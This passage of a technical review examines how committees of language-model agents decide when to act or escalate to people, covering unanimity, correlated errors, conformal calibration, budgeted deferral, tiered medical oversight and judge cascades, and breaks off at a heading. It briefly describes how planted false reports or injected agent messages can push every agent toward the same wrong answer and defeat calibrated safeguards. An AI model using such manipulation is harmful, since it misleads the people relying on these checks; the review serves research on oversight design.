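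Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The table shows the four largest categories and the two where the committee did worst, among those large enough to be informative.

| Category | Questions | Weighted vote | Vote after debate | Agents disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 82.9% | 13.0% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 13.8% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 79.6% | 11.7% |
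| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 73.0% | 24.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% | 59.3% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 20.0% |

Disagreement among the agents was a poor guide to which categories were hard. The committee got 21 of the 50 company questions wrong, but the agents disagreed on only 10, so at least 11 of their 40 unanimous answers were wrong. Some failures have simple remedies. For example, cryptocurrency questions often depend on the price at a particular moment, which a program can look up in a price database instead of searching news articles.

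### Settling only unanimous, confident answers

Kota's proposed rule settles a question automatically if all three agents give the same answer and their average confidence is above 0.91. It would have settled 563 of the 1,189 questions (47%), with 551 right and 12 wrong (97.87% accuracy), and sent the other 626 to people.

The table compares this rule with simpler ones. The last column applies the first section's cost rule, with a loss of 100 for each wrong settlement and 7 for each escalated question, including the reviewers' own errors.

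| What the committee settles | Settled | Wrong | Sent to people | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,189 | 203 | 0 | 20,300 |
| Unanimous answers | 978 | 114 | 211 | 12,877 |
| High-confidence answers | 609 | 32 | 580 | 7,260 |
| Unanimous, high-confidence answers | 563 | 12 | 626 | 5,582 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,189 | 8,323 |

With these costs, settling every unanimous answer is worse than sending every question to people. More than half of the majority vote's 203 errors were unanimous, so sending only split votes to people misses them. Kota calls agreement the strongest predictor of accuracy because unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time and split votes only 57.8%. But confidence better identifies which answers are safe to settle. Requiring both unanimity and confidence is better still, although it sends people 435 questions that the committee had answered correctly.

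Kota used the same questions to set the confidence cut-off and to score the rule. The cut-off, 0.91, is the median confidence on those questions. Using the median is less likely to overstate accuracy than searching for the most favourable cut-off, but the rule still needs testing on new questions. Agents might state their confidence differently on another set, and a set with more questions about companies would probably produce more errors.

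The sample also contains fewer than 1,189 independent questions, because the questions came from 703 markets, 486 of which supplied two each. A market might cover which company will go public, with a separate yes-or-no question for each company, so one bad search could cause two errors. If all 563 settled answers were independent, the 95% interval for the error rate would be 1.2% to 3.7%, and the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Even an error rate of 3.7% would be well within the 7% that the cost rule allows. The agreement rule looks promising for similar questions, but a developer should set the cut-off on one group of past cases and check it on another, as the next section describes.

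### What unanimity means when the evidence is identical

Giving all the agents the same sources makes it easier to compare the models but makes their agreement less informative. Suppose a set of sources is misleading 5% of the time, and each agent independently interprets its sources properly 90% of the time. An agent that misinterprets misleading sources gets the right answer by accident, so each agent is right 86% of the time. If three agents have the same sources, their unanimous answers are right 94.9% of the time. If each agent has its own sources, and the sets are misleading independently of one another, their unanimous answers are right 99.6% of the time.

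Unanimity in Kota's experiment therefore shows that three models interpreted one set of search results in the same way. It helps rule out a careless mistake by one agent, but not the possibility that the search missed a relevant article. A fourth agent reading the same ten articles would probably not have changed the answer about Glen Powell. A separate search might have, although searches of the same web often return the same pages. Sharing sources also creates a security risk that Kota did not test. Someone with money on the outcome could publish a false report, and one search could deliver it to every agent.

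### Adding agents to a unanimous committee

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied how committees of different sizes check database queries written by language models. A query can run without an error and still return the wrong data, so a committee accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Any other query would go to a person.

Six open models wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, making 492 queries. The same models then served as judges. Ullah and Serwadda checked which queries were correct by running each one on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a query written by a person. They tested every possible committee of one to six judges.

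| Judges | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 60% for the most lenient judges | Almost none for those judges, more for stricter ones |
| 2 or 3 | Below about 60% for the best committees | Very few for the best committees |
| 4 or 5 | Low, and similar across committees | More than in smaller committees |
| 6 | Continues the downward trend | Continues the upward trend |

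The direction of these trends follows from the rule, because an additional judge can veto a query that the others accepted but can't restore one that they rejected. The speed at which each kind of error changes matters more. Suppose each judge accepts 60% of wrong queries and 95% of correct ones. Six independent judges would together accept only 4.7% of the wrong queries, but they would also reject 26.5% of the correct ones, and with enough judges the committee would accept almost nothing. Correlated judges would reject fewer queries of both kinds.

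The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Committees that included the two strongest models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were often among the best at telling correct queries from wrong ones. CodeLlama 34B was useless at judging its own queries. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small committees of strong models, tested on queries from the model a team uses.

The evidence for a particular committee size is limited. Five of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every request, so the judges saw few wrong queries and the false-accept rates are imprecise. The study also didn't compare unanimity with rules that allow one or two dissenting votes.

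### When errors depend on the right answer

Li and Hai's theory, from July 2026, covers those intermediate rules. They choose the number of required approvals, k, that minimises

loss = share of good cases rejected + κ × share of bad cases accepted.

Here κ is the ratio of bad cases to good ones, multiplied by the loss from accepting a bad case relative to the loss from rejecting a good one. If bad and good cases are equally common and accepting a bad one causes twice the loss of rejecting a good one, κ is 2. The best k never falls as κ rises.

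The theory also lets errors be more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, or the reverse. Suppose five agents check queries. Each approves 80% of correct queries, independently of the others, and 28% of wrong ones. The 28% could arise in two ways. In one version, the agents err independently on wrong queries too. In the other, 10% of wrong queries contain a subtle flaw that fools all five, and each agent independently approves 20% of the rest. An agent's own error rates are identical in both versions (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28). With κ = 2, the results are:

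| Approvals required | Correct queries rejected | Wrong accepted, independent errors | Wrong accepted, shared flaw | Loss, independent errors | Loss, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 13.8% | 15.2% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The committee should require four approvals if errors are independent, but only three with the shared flaw. A stricter rule would still reject many more correct queries, without stopping the wrong ones that fool every agent. Shared errors can also raise the best threshold. If κ is 1, three approvals are best when errors are independent, but four are best when all five agents reject the same 10% of correct queries and their individual error rates stay the same.

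The example also shows how unanimity can be weaker evidence than a split vote. With the shared flaw and starting from even odds, a query with four approvals is 98.6% likely to be correct, but one with five is only 77% likely, because a single dissent rules out the flaw that fools everyone. Li and Hai found the same reversal in their own model, where eight approvals from a nine-member committee were stronger evidence than nine.

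Such reversals are probably uncommon. Li and Hai measured average correlations of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones for open models from different families, although the gap was larger for some pairs. Kota's unanimous answers were also much more accurate than the split ones. Measuring performance separately for yes and no answers matters more in practice. Kota's rule treats a unanimous yes and a unanimous no alike, but the no is weaker evidence if the agents often say no merely because they lack confirmation, as in the four examples.

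Choosing k carefully matters most when the agents differ. Li and Hai found that the threshold that allowed for correlation reduced average loss by about 20% compared with a simple majority in committees that included different models, but by only 2% when the committee was one model sampled three times.

Larger committees did not always help either. Increasing the committee from 3 to 25 models lowered the majority vote's loss on three of the four tasks, but raised it from 0.895 to 0.921 on checking mathematical solutions, where many small models performed close to chance.

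### When nearly every vote is unanimous

A committee can also be unanimous because all its agents lean towards the same answer whatever the evidence. *Unanimously Bullish* found this in daily stock recommendations that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave separately between February and November 2026. On the 189 occasions when all three agreed to buy or sell a stock, they chose to buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen.

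The study counted a recommendation to buy as correct if the stock's price was higher 20 trading days later. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so their votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, almost the same as the average for a single model. A majority of three independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

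An accuracy of 60% is hard to judge by itself, because stocks often rise. The fair comparison is with the share of all days on which the stocks in the study rose.

| | Unanimous buys that were right | All stocks that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 61.9% | 53.2% |
| After a fall | 69.0% | 61.9% |

Taken at face value, these gaps give a unanimous buy a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, and even that may be too high. Across all its calls in calm markets, nearly all of them buys, Claude was right only 48.1% of the time, below the 53.2% for stocks in general. The gap for unanimous buys may therefore reflect which stocks and dates happened to get recommendations from all three models. The table also covers only 155 unanimous buys, many with overlapping 20-day periods.

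The study proves that as the agents' shared bias towards buying grows, unanimous buy decisions become almost certain, and their accuracy approaches how often stocks rise. An agent that always says "buy" has exactly that accuracy, and adding more agents like it doesn't change the accuracy.

The measured agreement may be somewhat too high because the study left out recommendations to hold. If two models recommended buying and the third recommended holding, the case didn't count as a disagreement. A committee should record hold recommendations as abstentions, since they may be the only sign of doubt.

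Before relying on unanimity, a developer can compare how often it occurs when the committee is right and when it is wrong. In Kota's data, the agents were unanimous on 87.6% of the questions the majority got right and 56.2% of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. They were unanimous with high confidence on 55.9% of the first group and 5.9% of the second, a ratio of about 9.5.

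## Setting the threshold for escalation from past cases

A developer can avoid a weakness of Kota's rule by setting the cut-off on one group of past cases and testing it on another. They also don't have to work out how strongly the agents' errors are correlated, because the past cases already include any mistakes the agents tend to share.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, do this with a method they call Conformal Social Choice, which they published in April 2026 and revised in October. It works on multiple-choice questions:

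1. Three models answer separately, then revise their answers over three rounds of debate. In every round, each model states a probability for each option.
2. The method averages the three models' probabilities.
3. Past cases with known answers set a cut-off.
4. Every option whose average reaches the cut-off enters a set of candidates.
5. If the set has one candidate, the committee acts on it. If it has several, the committee escalates the case along with the list. If it has none, the case goes to full review.

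Suppose the cut-off is 0.10 and the two leading options have averages of 0.85 and 0.11. Both are candidates, so the committee escalates the case even though it strongly favours one answer. If the averages were 0.88 and 0.09, it would act.

### Calculating the cut-off

The cut-off comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. "Split" means that the cases that set the cut-off are separate from the ones that trained the model. Each past case gets a score, which is 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave to the right answer. If α is the share of sets that may miss the right answer and n is the number of past cases, then

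k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

cut-off = 1 − the k-th smallest score.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.90, the cut-off is 0.10.

The guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one pool of questions satisfy this, but questions from last year's exam and this year's may not. If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case the set contains the right answer.

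The agents' stated probabilities don't have to be accurate. If the agents are overconfident, their average probability for the right answer will be very low in some past cases, which lowers the cut-off and enlarges the sets.

With fewer than 19 past cases, no cut-off can guarantee 95%, so every option has to go into the set. Even with 99, the guarantee is an average over all the samples of past cases the developer might have drawn. For one particular sample, the true share of sets containing the right answer will usually be between 90% and 98%.

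### How often debate ended in a wrong consensus

Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. They used 8,312 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, most with ten options. They used half the questions to set a separate cut-off for each subject and round, and the other half to test the results.

Debate raised the accuracy of a majority vote in every subject (from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering, for instance), but it also produced many wrong consensuses. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended with all three agents on the same wrong answer. Of the 2,195 questions where the agents agreed from the start, only 117 (5.3%) ended that way. As in Kota's experiment, initial agreement was much better evidence that an answer was correct than agreement reached through discussion.

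When a committee agrees on a wrong answer, a majority of its agents often held that answer before the debate began. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of agents that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous. The final answer matched the initial majority 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, and wrong unanimous answers came most often from the initial majority.

Debate can make a committee lose right answers it already has. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running the small model Ministral-3-8B first worked independently on a set of hard arithmetic problems, and for 53.0% of the problems, at least one agent found the right answer. After debate, the team's accuracy was 20.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 23.9% above, because they cover all the problems, not just the disputed ones.

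### What the candidate sets caught

By the end of the debates in Wang and colleagues' test, the agents were unanimous on 4,020 questions and wrong on 586 of them. With α = 0.05, the set had more than one candidate for 480 of the 586 (81.9%), so the committee would have escalated them. It would also have escalated 31.9% of the 3,434 correct consensuses. Unanimous answers were right 85.4% of the time overall, and about 95.7% of the time when they were not escalated.

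With a loss of 100 for each wrong action and 7 for each escalation, as in the first section, acting on every consensus would have led to a total loss of 58,600. Escalating every consensus would have reduced the total to 28,140, and escalating only the flagged ones would have reduced it to 21,625.

The results varied widely by subject. The table's last column gives the automation rate if the committee acts in the first round that leaves a single candidate.

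| Subject | Wrong consensuses | Flagged | Correct consensuses | Flagged | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% | 87.2% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 494 | 18.8% | 78.8% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% | 63% |

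In mathematics, the method let 31 of the 35 wrong consensuses through. The agents' leading answer was right about 94% of the time, so sets containing only that answer came close to the 95% target. The cut-off in the final round was 0.26, which few second choices reached. The method worked as designed, since a 95% target allows the sets to miss the right answer on 5% of questions, and nearly all the shared errors fell within that 5%.

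In law, the leading answer was right only about 66% of the time. For the set to include the right answer 95% of the time, the cut-off had to fall to 0.003, and the average set contained 6.9 options. The method flagged right and wrong consensus answers at nearly the same rate, so a flag mainly showed that the committee was unreliable in law and was almost no evidence that a particular answer was wrong.

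More accurate models would probably make results in other subjects resemble those in mathematics, so developers would need a stricter target to catch the remaining errors. But a stricter target can make the sets too large to be useful. With a target of 99%, the average set in law had 8.6 options before debate and 9.2 after one round, and the method never narrowed a question to one option. Debate makes agents more confident even when they are wrong, so the right answer sometimes ends up with a probability close to zero, and the cut-off has to fall almost that low to include it. The strict target worked better in mathematics before any debate. It left a single option for 46.2% of questions, and 99.7% of those options were right.

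Wang and colleagues found similar overall results on other question sets, but the method escalated more cases unnecessarily. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it flagged 90.8% of wrong consensuses but also 74.2% of correct ones.

### Simpler cut-offs

Much simpler rules caught nearly as many errors as the candidate sets. Wang and colleagues compared the sets with three such rules: a fixed cut-off on the leading option's average probability, the same kind of cut-off tuned on past cases, and a tuned cut-off on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

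| Rule | Wrong consensuses flagged | Correct consensuses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Leading option below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Leading option below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

With the costs above, the fixed cut-off of 0.95 would have given a loss of 21,795, almost the same as the candidate sets' 21,625. The cut-off was also much better at catching errors in mathematics, where it flagged 60.0% of wrong consensuses and 6.3% of correct ones.

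The candidate set adds a statistical guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the reviewer. A list of two may save the reviewer a lot of time, but a list of seven out of ten possible answers probably won't. Reviewers also need to be free to choose an answer outside the list, because some lists will omit the right one.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal Social Choice guarantees that, at a round chosen in advance, its set of answers contains the right one at least 95% of the time on average. The measured rate was between 93.0% and 97.6% for every subject and round.

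The committee's actions can still be right less than 95% of the time. Suppose the method produces one candidate for 20 questions and several for another 80. If all 80 larger sets contain the right answer but 5 of the 20 single candidates are wrong, 95% of the sets contain the right answer, but only 75% of the committee's actions are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a method for single models that instead controls the error rate among the answers the model gives.

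An average can also hide worse results in some group of cases. Calibrating each subject separately helps, but the same problem can arise within a subject. In law, for example, the committee might do worse on tax cases than on contract cases.

The guarantee doesn't apply if the committee stops at whichever round first leaves a single candidate. Each round has its own 5% chance of missing the right answer, so the chance of a miss in at least one of four rounds could be as high as 20%. Stopping this way also selects the smallest sets, which leave the least room for error. In engineering, a committee using this policy was right on 96.9% of the questions it settled before debate, 96.6% after one round, 84.6% after two and 70.0% after three, though the last figure covers only about ten questions. In law, single candidates that appeared before the final round were right 90.0% of the time, but there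 were only about 30 of them.

### A budget for wrong actions

A second method from the same team limits wrong actions directly and lets the committee stop at any round. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026; ICML) uses similar past debates to estimate how reliable the current answer is.

The method describes each debate by the average probability of the leading option and its lead over the runner-up. After each round, it finds the k past debates that were most similar at that stage and calculates a cautious estimate of the chance that the current answer is right:

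lower bound = share of the k debates that were right − allowance for differences − √(ln(12/δ) / 2k).

The method needs the allowance for differences because the past debates are similar but not identical to the new one. The square root allows for chance in a sample of k debates. Here δ is the accepted probability that chance makes any of the bounds too high. The number 12 is the total number of bounds, one for each combination of four rounds and three values of k (128, 256 and 512). In each round, the method uses the highest of the three bounds. If that bound reaches the required level, the committee acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and the committee escalates the case if no round reaches that level.

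The developer sets a budget, β, for the share of all cases in which the committee acts and is wrong. The budget has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here α is the chance of error that remains when the bound is valid, and ε allows for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. For example, a committee could divide β = 0.15 into δ = 0.03, α = 0.10 and ε = 0.02. It then acts only if the lower bound is at least 1 − α = 0.90. Suppose 508 of the 512 most similar debates reached the right answer and the allowance for differences is 0.01. The bound is 0.992 − 0.010 − 0.076 = 0.906, so the committee acts.

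With this budget, the committee acted on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions and was right on 98.0% of those. It acted wrongly on 0.6% of all questions, far below the permitted 15%. A developer who could accept 15% would find this too cautious. A simple confidence cut-off tuned to the same budget acted on 97.3% of questions and was wrong on 14.5% of all questions.

With a budget of 0.10, the committee escalated everything. With δ and ε unchanged, α is 0.05, so the bound has to reach 0.95. Even if all 512 similar debates were right and the allowance for differences were zero, the bound would be only 0.924. Reaching 0.95 would take about 1,200 similar debates, all right. For the same reason, the committee could never act if it required a lower bound of 0.93, the first section's threshold.

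### Budgets that grow with the error rate

Wang and colleagues used much larger budgets for their main results, setting them in proportion to each benchmark's error rate. On MMLU-Pro the budget was 0.38, although the committee would have been wrong only about 16% of the time if it had acted on every final answer. With this budget, the committee acted on 71.1% of questions and was right on 93.9% of those.

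The paper emphasises that wrong actions used only 9% to 12% of the budget on the four benchmarks where the method worked best. This low share is weak evidence of safety, because the team chose budgets that kept it at or below 10% on the training data.

Scaling the budget to the error rate also allows the most errors in the hardest subjects. When the team applied the same multiplier to each MMLU-Pro subject, law had a budget of 0.80. The committee acted on 74.3% of law questions and was right on only 73.0% of those. Mathematics had a budget of 0.14, and the committee escalated every question, even though its answers were right about 94% of the time. If mistakes in the two subjects are equally serious, the committee escalated the wrong one. It's better to set the budget by how serious an error would be, even if the committee then escalates nearly all law questions.

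A simple confidence cut-off, tuned to act on about the same share of cases, was about as accurate as the more complex Budgeted Act-or-Defer method, with differences of at most 1.6 percentage points. The advantage of Budgeted Act-or-Defer is that the developer can choose a limit on wrong actions in advance and get an operating rule from it, provided the method's assumptions hold.

One of those assumptions is hard to check. The team set ε to 0.02 and tested that value by adding two more numbers to the description of each debate, which barely changed the predictions. But both numbers come from the same averaged probabilities, so the test couldn't reveal whether those averages leave out important information, such as a flaw in one agent's argument.

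### Comparing the two promises

| | Conformal Social Choice | Budgeted Act-or-Defer |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How often the candidate set omits the right answer | How often the committee acts and is wrong, as a share of all cases |
| When the committee can stop | At a round fixed in advance | At any round |
| What it assumes | Past and new cases are exchangeable | The same, and the allowances for differences and lost information are large enough |
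| What a reviewer receives | A list of plausible answers | The case, without a list |

Conformal Social Choice provides a weaker guarantee than Budgeted Act-or-Defer, but one that is easier to defend. The guarantee in Budgeted Act-or-Defer is closer to what a developer needs, but it depends on allowances that nobody can fully verify.

Neither method directly guarantees the accuracy of the answers that the committee acts on, which is what the first section's cost rule requires. For Budgeted Act-or-Defer, the budget implies that the error rate among those answers is at most α + ε + δ/(automation rate). With a budget of 0.15 and an automation rate of 29.8%, this is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03/0.298, or about 22%. The method therefore guarantees only that at least 78% of the committee's actions are right, although 98.0% were right in the test. A developer who needs 93% should also measure accuracy on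 past cases that were not used to set the threshold.

### Old biases and new ones

Calibration can compensate for a shared bias already present in the past cases, even if nobody knows its cause. Suppose all the agents misread a certain kind of question, which makes up 10% of cases, and give the right answer an average score of only 0.02 each time. To include the right answer in 95% of past cases, the cut-off has to fall to 0.02 or lower. The sets then grow, so the committee escalates more cases and acts on fewer of its mistakes, although it still misreads the questions.

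A less common bias can go uncorrected. If the agents misread only 4% of cases, the sets can omit the right answer in every one of those cases and still meet a 95% target, much as they did in mathematics.

If the bias appears only after calibration, the old cut-off does not protect against it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10 when a new model version starts to misread 10% of cases. The right answer drops out of the set in all of those cases, and the share of sets that contain it falls from 95% to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. If the agents are confident, their shared wrong answer will often be the only candidate, so the committee will act on it. A new prompt, or a new source that every agent reads, could have the same effect.

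Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured one such change. They set a cut-off for four small open models answering alone, aiming for 90% of the models' answer sets to contain the right answer. They then showed the models the same questions with invented messages from other agents. When these agents all gave the same wrong answer, the share of sets containing the right answer fell to 74%. It rose to about 94% when the agents disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer.

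Averaging the four models didn't solve the problem, because they had all read the same misleading messages. The averaged sets still contained the right answer 76% of the time, but on a group of questions where the models had been unsure from the start, that rate fell from 87% to 47%. Anyone who can add messages to a debate could therefore weaken a safeguard that developers calibrated without those messages.

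Conformal Social Choice may still work in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues calibrated it on completed debates, so their past cases already included agents persuading one another of wrong answers. The cut-off would become unreliable if agents did this more often than in those cases. Developers should therefore calibrate on the whole procedure they will use, and recalibrate when they change the models, prompts or sources.

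They can look for unexpected changes by checking a random sample of recent cases. If the sets still contain the right answer 95% of the time, a sample of 100 has only about a 3% chance of including ten or more misses. If the true figure has fallen to 85.5%, that chance is about 93%. The sample has to include cases that the committee settled itself, because reviewers normally see only the escalated ones, and a new shared bias does the most damage in cases that no one reviews.

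## Whom to escalate to: tiers of AI agents and human reviewers in medicine

Escalating a case helps only if the next decider is more likely to be right about it than the committee is. The first section's cost rule includes the reviewer's error rate, h, but a rate measured on all cases will usually be too low, because committees escalate the harder ones. Suppose a doctor is right on 98% of the 700 cases that a committee would settle itself and on 70% of the 300 that it escalates. The doctor's overall accuracy is about 90%, which would give an h of 0.10 and a threshold for acting of 0.85. On the escalated cases, h is 0.30 and the threshold drops to 0.65. A committee that is 75% sure of its answer should then act on it, unless it can find a better reviewer or safely abstain.

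### How Tiered Agentic Oversight works

Hospitals already pass difficult cases from nurses to physicians to specialists. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a similar hierarchy of AI agents to check medical requests for safety risks:

1. A recruiter agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist.
2. A router agent assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 has up to three agents and screens for obvious risks. Tier 2 has up to two and reviews the case in depth. Tier 3 has one, for the most difficult cases.
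3. Starting in the lowest tier, each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons, and a yes-or-no recommendation on escalating. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns and make a joint recommendation.
4. If any agent or the joint recommendation favours escalation, the next tier decides whether to accept the case.
5. When the case stops moving up, a final agent reads all the opinions and writes the decision.

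In one example, a doctor asked for a 50-word text message apologising to a patient for prescribing the wrong medicines. The patient had kidney failure and a pacemaker. The tier 1 pharmacist rated the risk high and escalated, tier 2 agreed, and tier 3 rated it critical. The final decision was to investigate the error and its effects immediately.

Because one agent's flag is enough to request escalation, tier 1 should miss few dangerous cases. If three agents each flagged 70% of these cases independently, together they would flag 97.3%. But the next tier can refuse the request. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of tier 1's attempted escalations, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of tier 2's. These rates don't show whether the refused cases needed more review.

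The system can also request human review, and did so more often when the final agent was confident, mostly because those cases carried a high or critical risk. This fits the cost rule, under which a committee that is 95% sure should act because it clears the first section's threshold of 0.93. If an error costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.975 and the same committee should escalate.

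### Benchmarks and ablations

Kim and colleagues compared the system with single agents, voting, debate and other designs. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on four of their five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | One agent | Best alternative | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming | Appropriate replies to risky medical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Right answers about physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
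| Medical Triage | Choices that match a given ethical principle | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Safe replies to harmful requests with images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

On the fifth, MedSafetyBench, the tiered system scored 4.85 out of 5 and debate scored 4.81. The paper describes low scores on this benchmark as safer but treats high ones as better, presumably because the team reversed the scale. Most of the gains are small, and the paper doesn't test whether they are statistically significant. With OpenAI's o3, one agent playing all three tiers scored higher on MedSafetyBench than the full system (4.98 vs. 4.89).

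The team then removed or rearranged parts of the system. Removing tier 1 lowered the MedSafetyBench score most and removing tier 3 lowered it least, as expected, since tier 1 has more agents and normally handles every case. Putting the strongest models in tier 1 and weaker ones in the upper tiers was nearly as safe as using the strongest everywhere. The reverse order was less safe, probably because cases that tier 1 fails to flag never reach the upper tiers.

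On the triage tasks, the tiered system's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, while majority voting levelled off at about 63%. This comparison is biased towards the tiered system, because the team reported the best arrangement of tiers it found for each number of agents.

### Six doctors and 20 triage decisions

Six doctors also worked through 20 triage scenarios. They first chose a treatment, then saw a flowchart of the agents' assessments and the system's recommendation, and commented on both. The system alone was right in 8 scenarios (40%). With the doctors' feedback it was right in 12 (60%), including all 8 from before. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%.

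This is weak evidence that human review helps, because all four changes would help one time in 16 even if each were equally likely to help or harm. It is also unclear which answers the study counted as right. If it scored answers by whether they match a given ethical principle, as the triage benchmark does, a doctor with different priorities would lose points without making a medical error.

The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight (a reliability of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). They hardly agreed on whether the recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how confident they were that the system had handled the risks (−0.10). Deciding which cases need a person may therefore be easier than judging the recommendation.

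### From a cheap judge to a stronger one

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use language models to predict which of two AI-written answers people would prefer, starting with the cheapest model. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the cases on which Mistral-7B isn't confident enough, and GPT-4 takes what remains. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

The method depends on a good measure of confidence. Models asked directly for their confidence gave figures that were far too high, so Jung and colleagues had each judge simulate several people. For each person, the judge receives a few example preferences and gives a probability for each answer. If the probabilities for the first answer are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge chooses that answer with a confidence of 0.66, the average. For GPT-4, simulating people cut the average gap between confidence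 and agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10 on one benchmark.

The method then uses past cases with human labels to set each judge's confidence threshold. Starting from the strictest threshold, it counts how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the cases it would settle, and calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate that allows for chance. It relaxes the threshold until this limit would exceed the permitted rate. Suppose the permitted rate is 10% and a threshold lets the judge settle 200 past cases. The threshold passes with 12 disagreements, which give an upper limit of about 8.8%, but fails with 15, which give a limit of about 10.5% even though the observed rate is 7.5%.

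The developer chooses the probability (90% in the experiments) that the calibration produces thresholds at which the settled answers agree with people at least as often as required. Unlike the two methods in the previous section, this one directly guarantees the accuracy of the answers it settles, if the human majority is right and new cases resemble past ones. The method also worked when past and new cases involved answers from different AI models.

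The table shows results on ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 judging every case agreed with people 77.8% of the time.

| Judges | Required agreement | Settled by the judges | Left for people | Cost relative to GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 85% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0.13 |

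Each version met its target in just over 90% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Weak judges can therefore meet the same target by deciding fewer cases, but the extra human review may cost more than using them saves. Leaving out GPT-4 sends 93 more of every 1,000 cases to people, which adds 15.5 hours of work at ten minutes per case.

The cases the judges declined were also harder for people. In a separate check, individual annotators matched the human majority on 81.5% of those cases, compared with 90.2% of the cases the judges settled.

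Kim and colleagues' results support putting the strongest model first, while Jung and colleagues start with the weakest. Calibration probably explains the difference. Jung and colleagues let the weakest judge settle a case only when its confidence reaches a level that proved reliable on labelled cases. Tier 1 in Kim and colleagues' system has no such check, so its model has to detect danger reliably by itself.

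### When the higher tier is a related model

In Kim and colleagues' main tests, one model played every role, so the tier 3 specialist had the same medical knowledge as the tier 1 nurse and differed only in its instructions. The team acknowledges that such agents may make the same errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, likewise warns that AI judges may share failures with the models they assess or favour the output of related models.

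Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a committee escalates 300 of 1,000 cases, and its leading answer is right on 180 of those 300. Suppose also that two stronger models are each right on 850 of the 1,000.

| | Right on the 700 settled cases | Right on the 300 escalated cases | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related model | 660 | 190 | 10 |
| Unrelated model | 635 | 215 | 35 |

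The unrelated model is much more useful here, although both have the same overall accuracy. A model from a different company may still make the same mistakes, since false agreement was nearly as common between model families as within them. Developers should compare candidates on past escalated cases. They should also have the higher tier answer before it reads the lower tier's opinions, so that it doesn't simply adopt them.

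As with the methods in the previous section, Jung and colleagues' guarantee still holds when the past cases already contain the shared errors, but these errors cause more cases to go to people.

### How often human reviewers catch the errors

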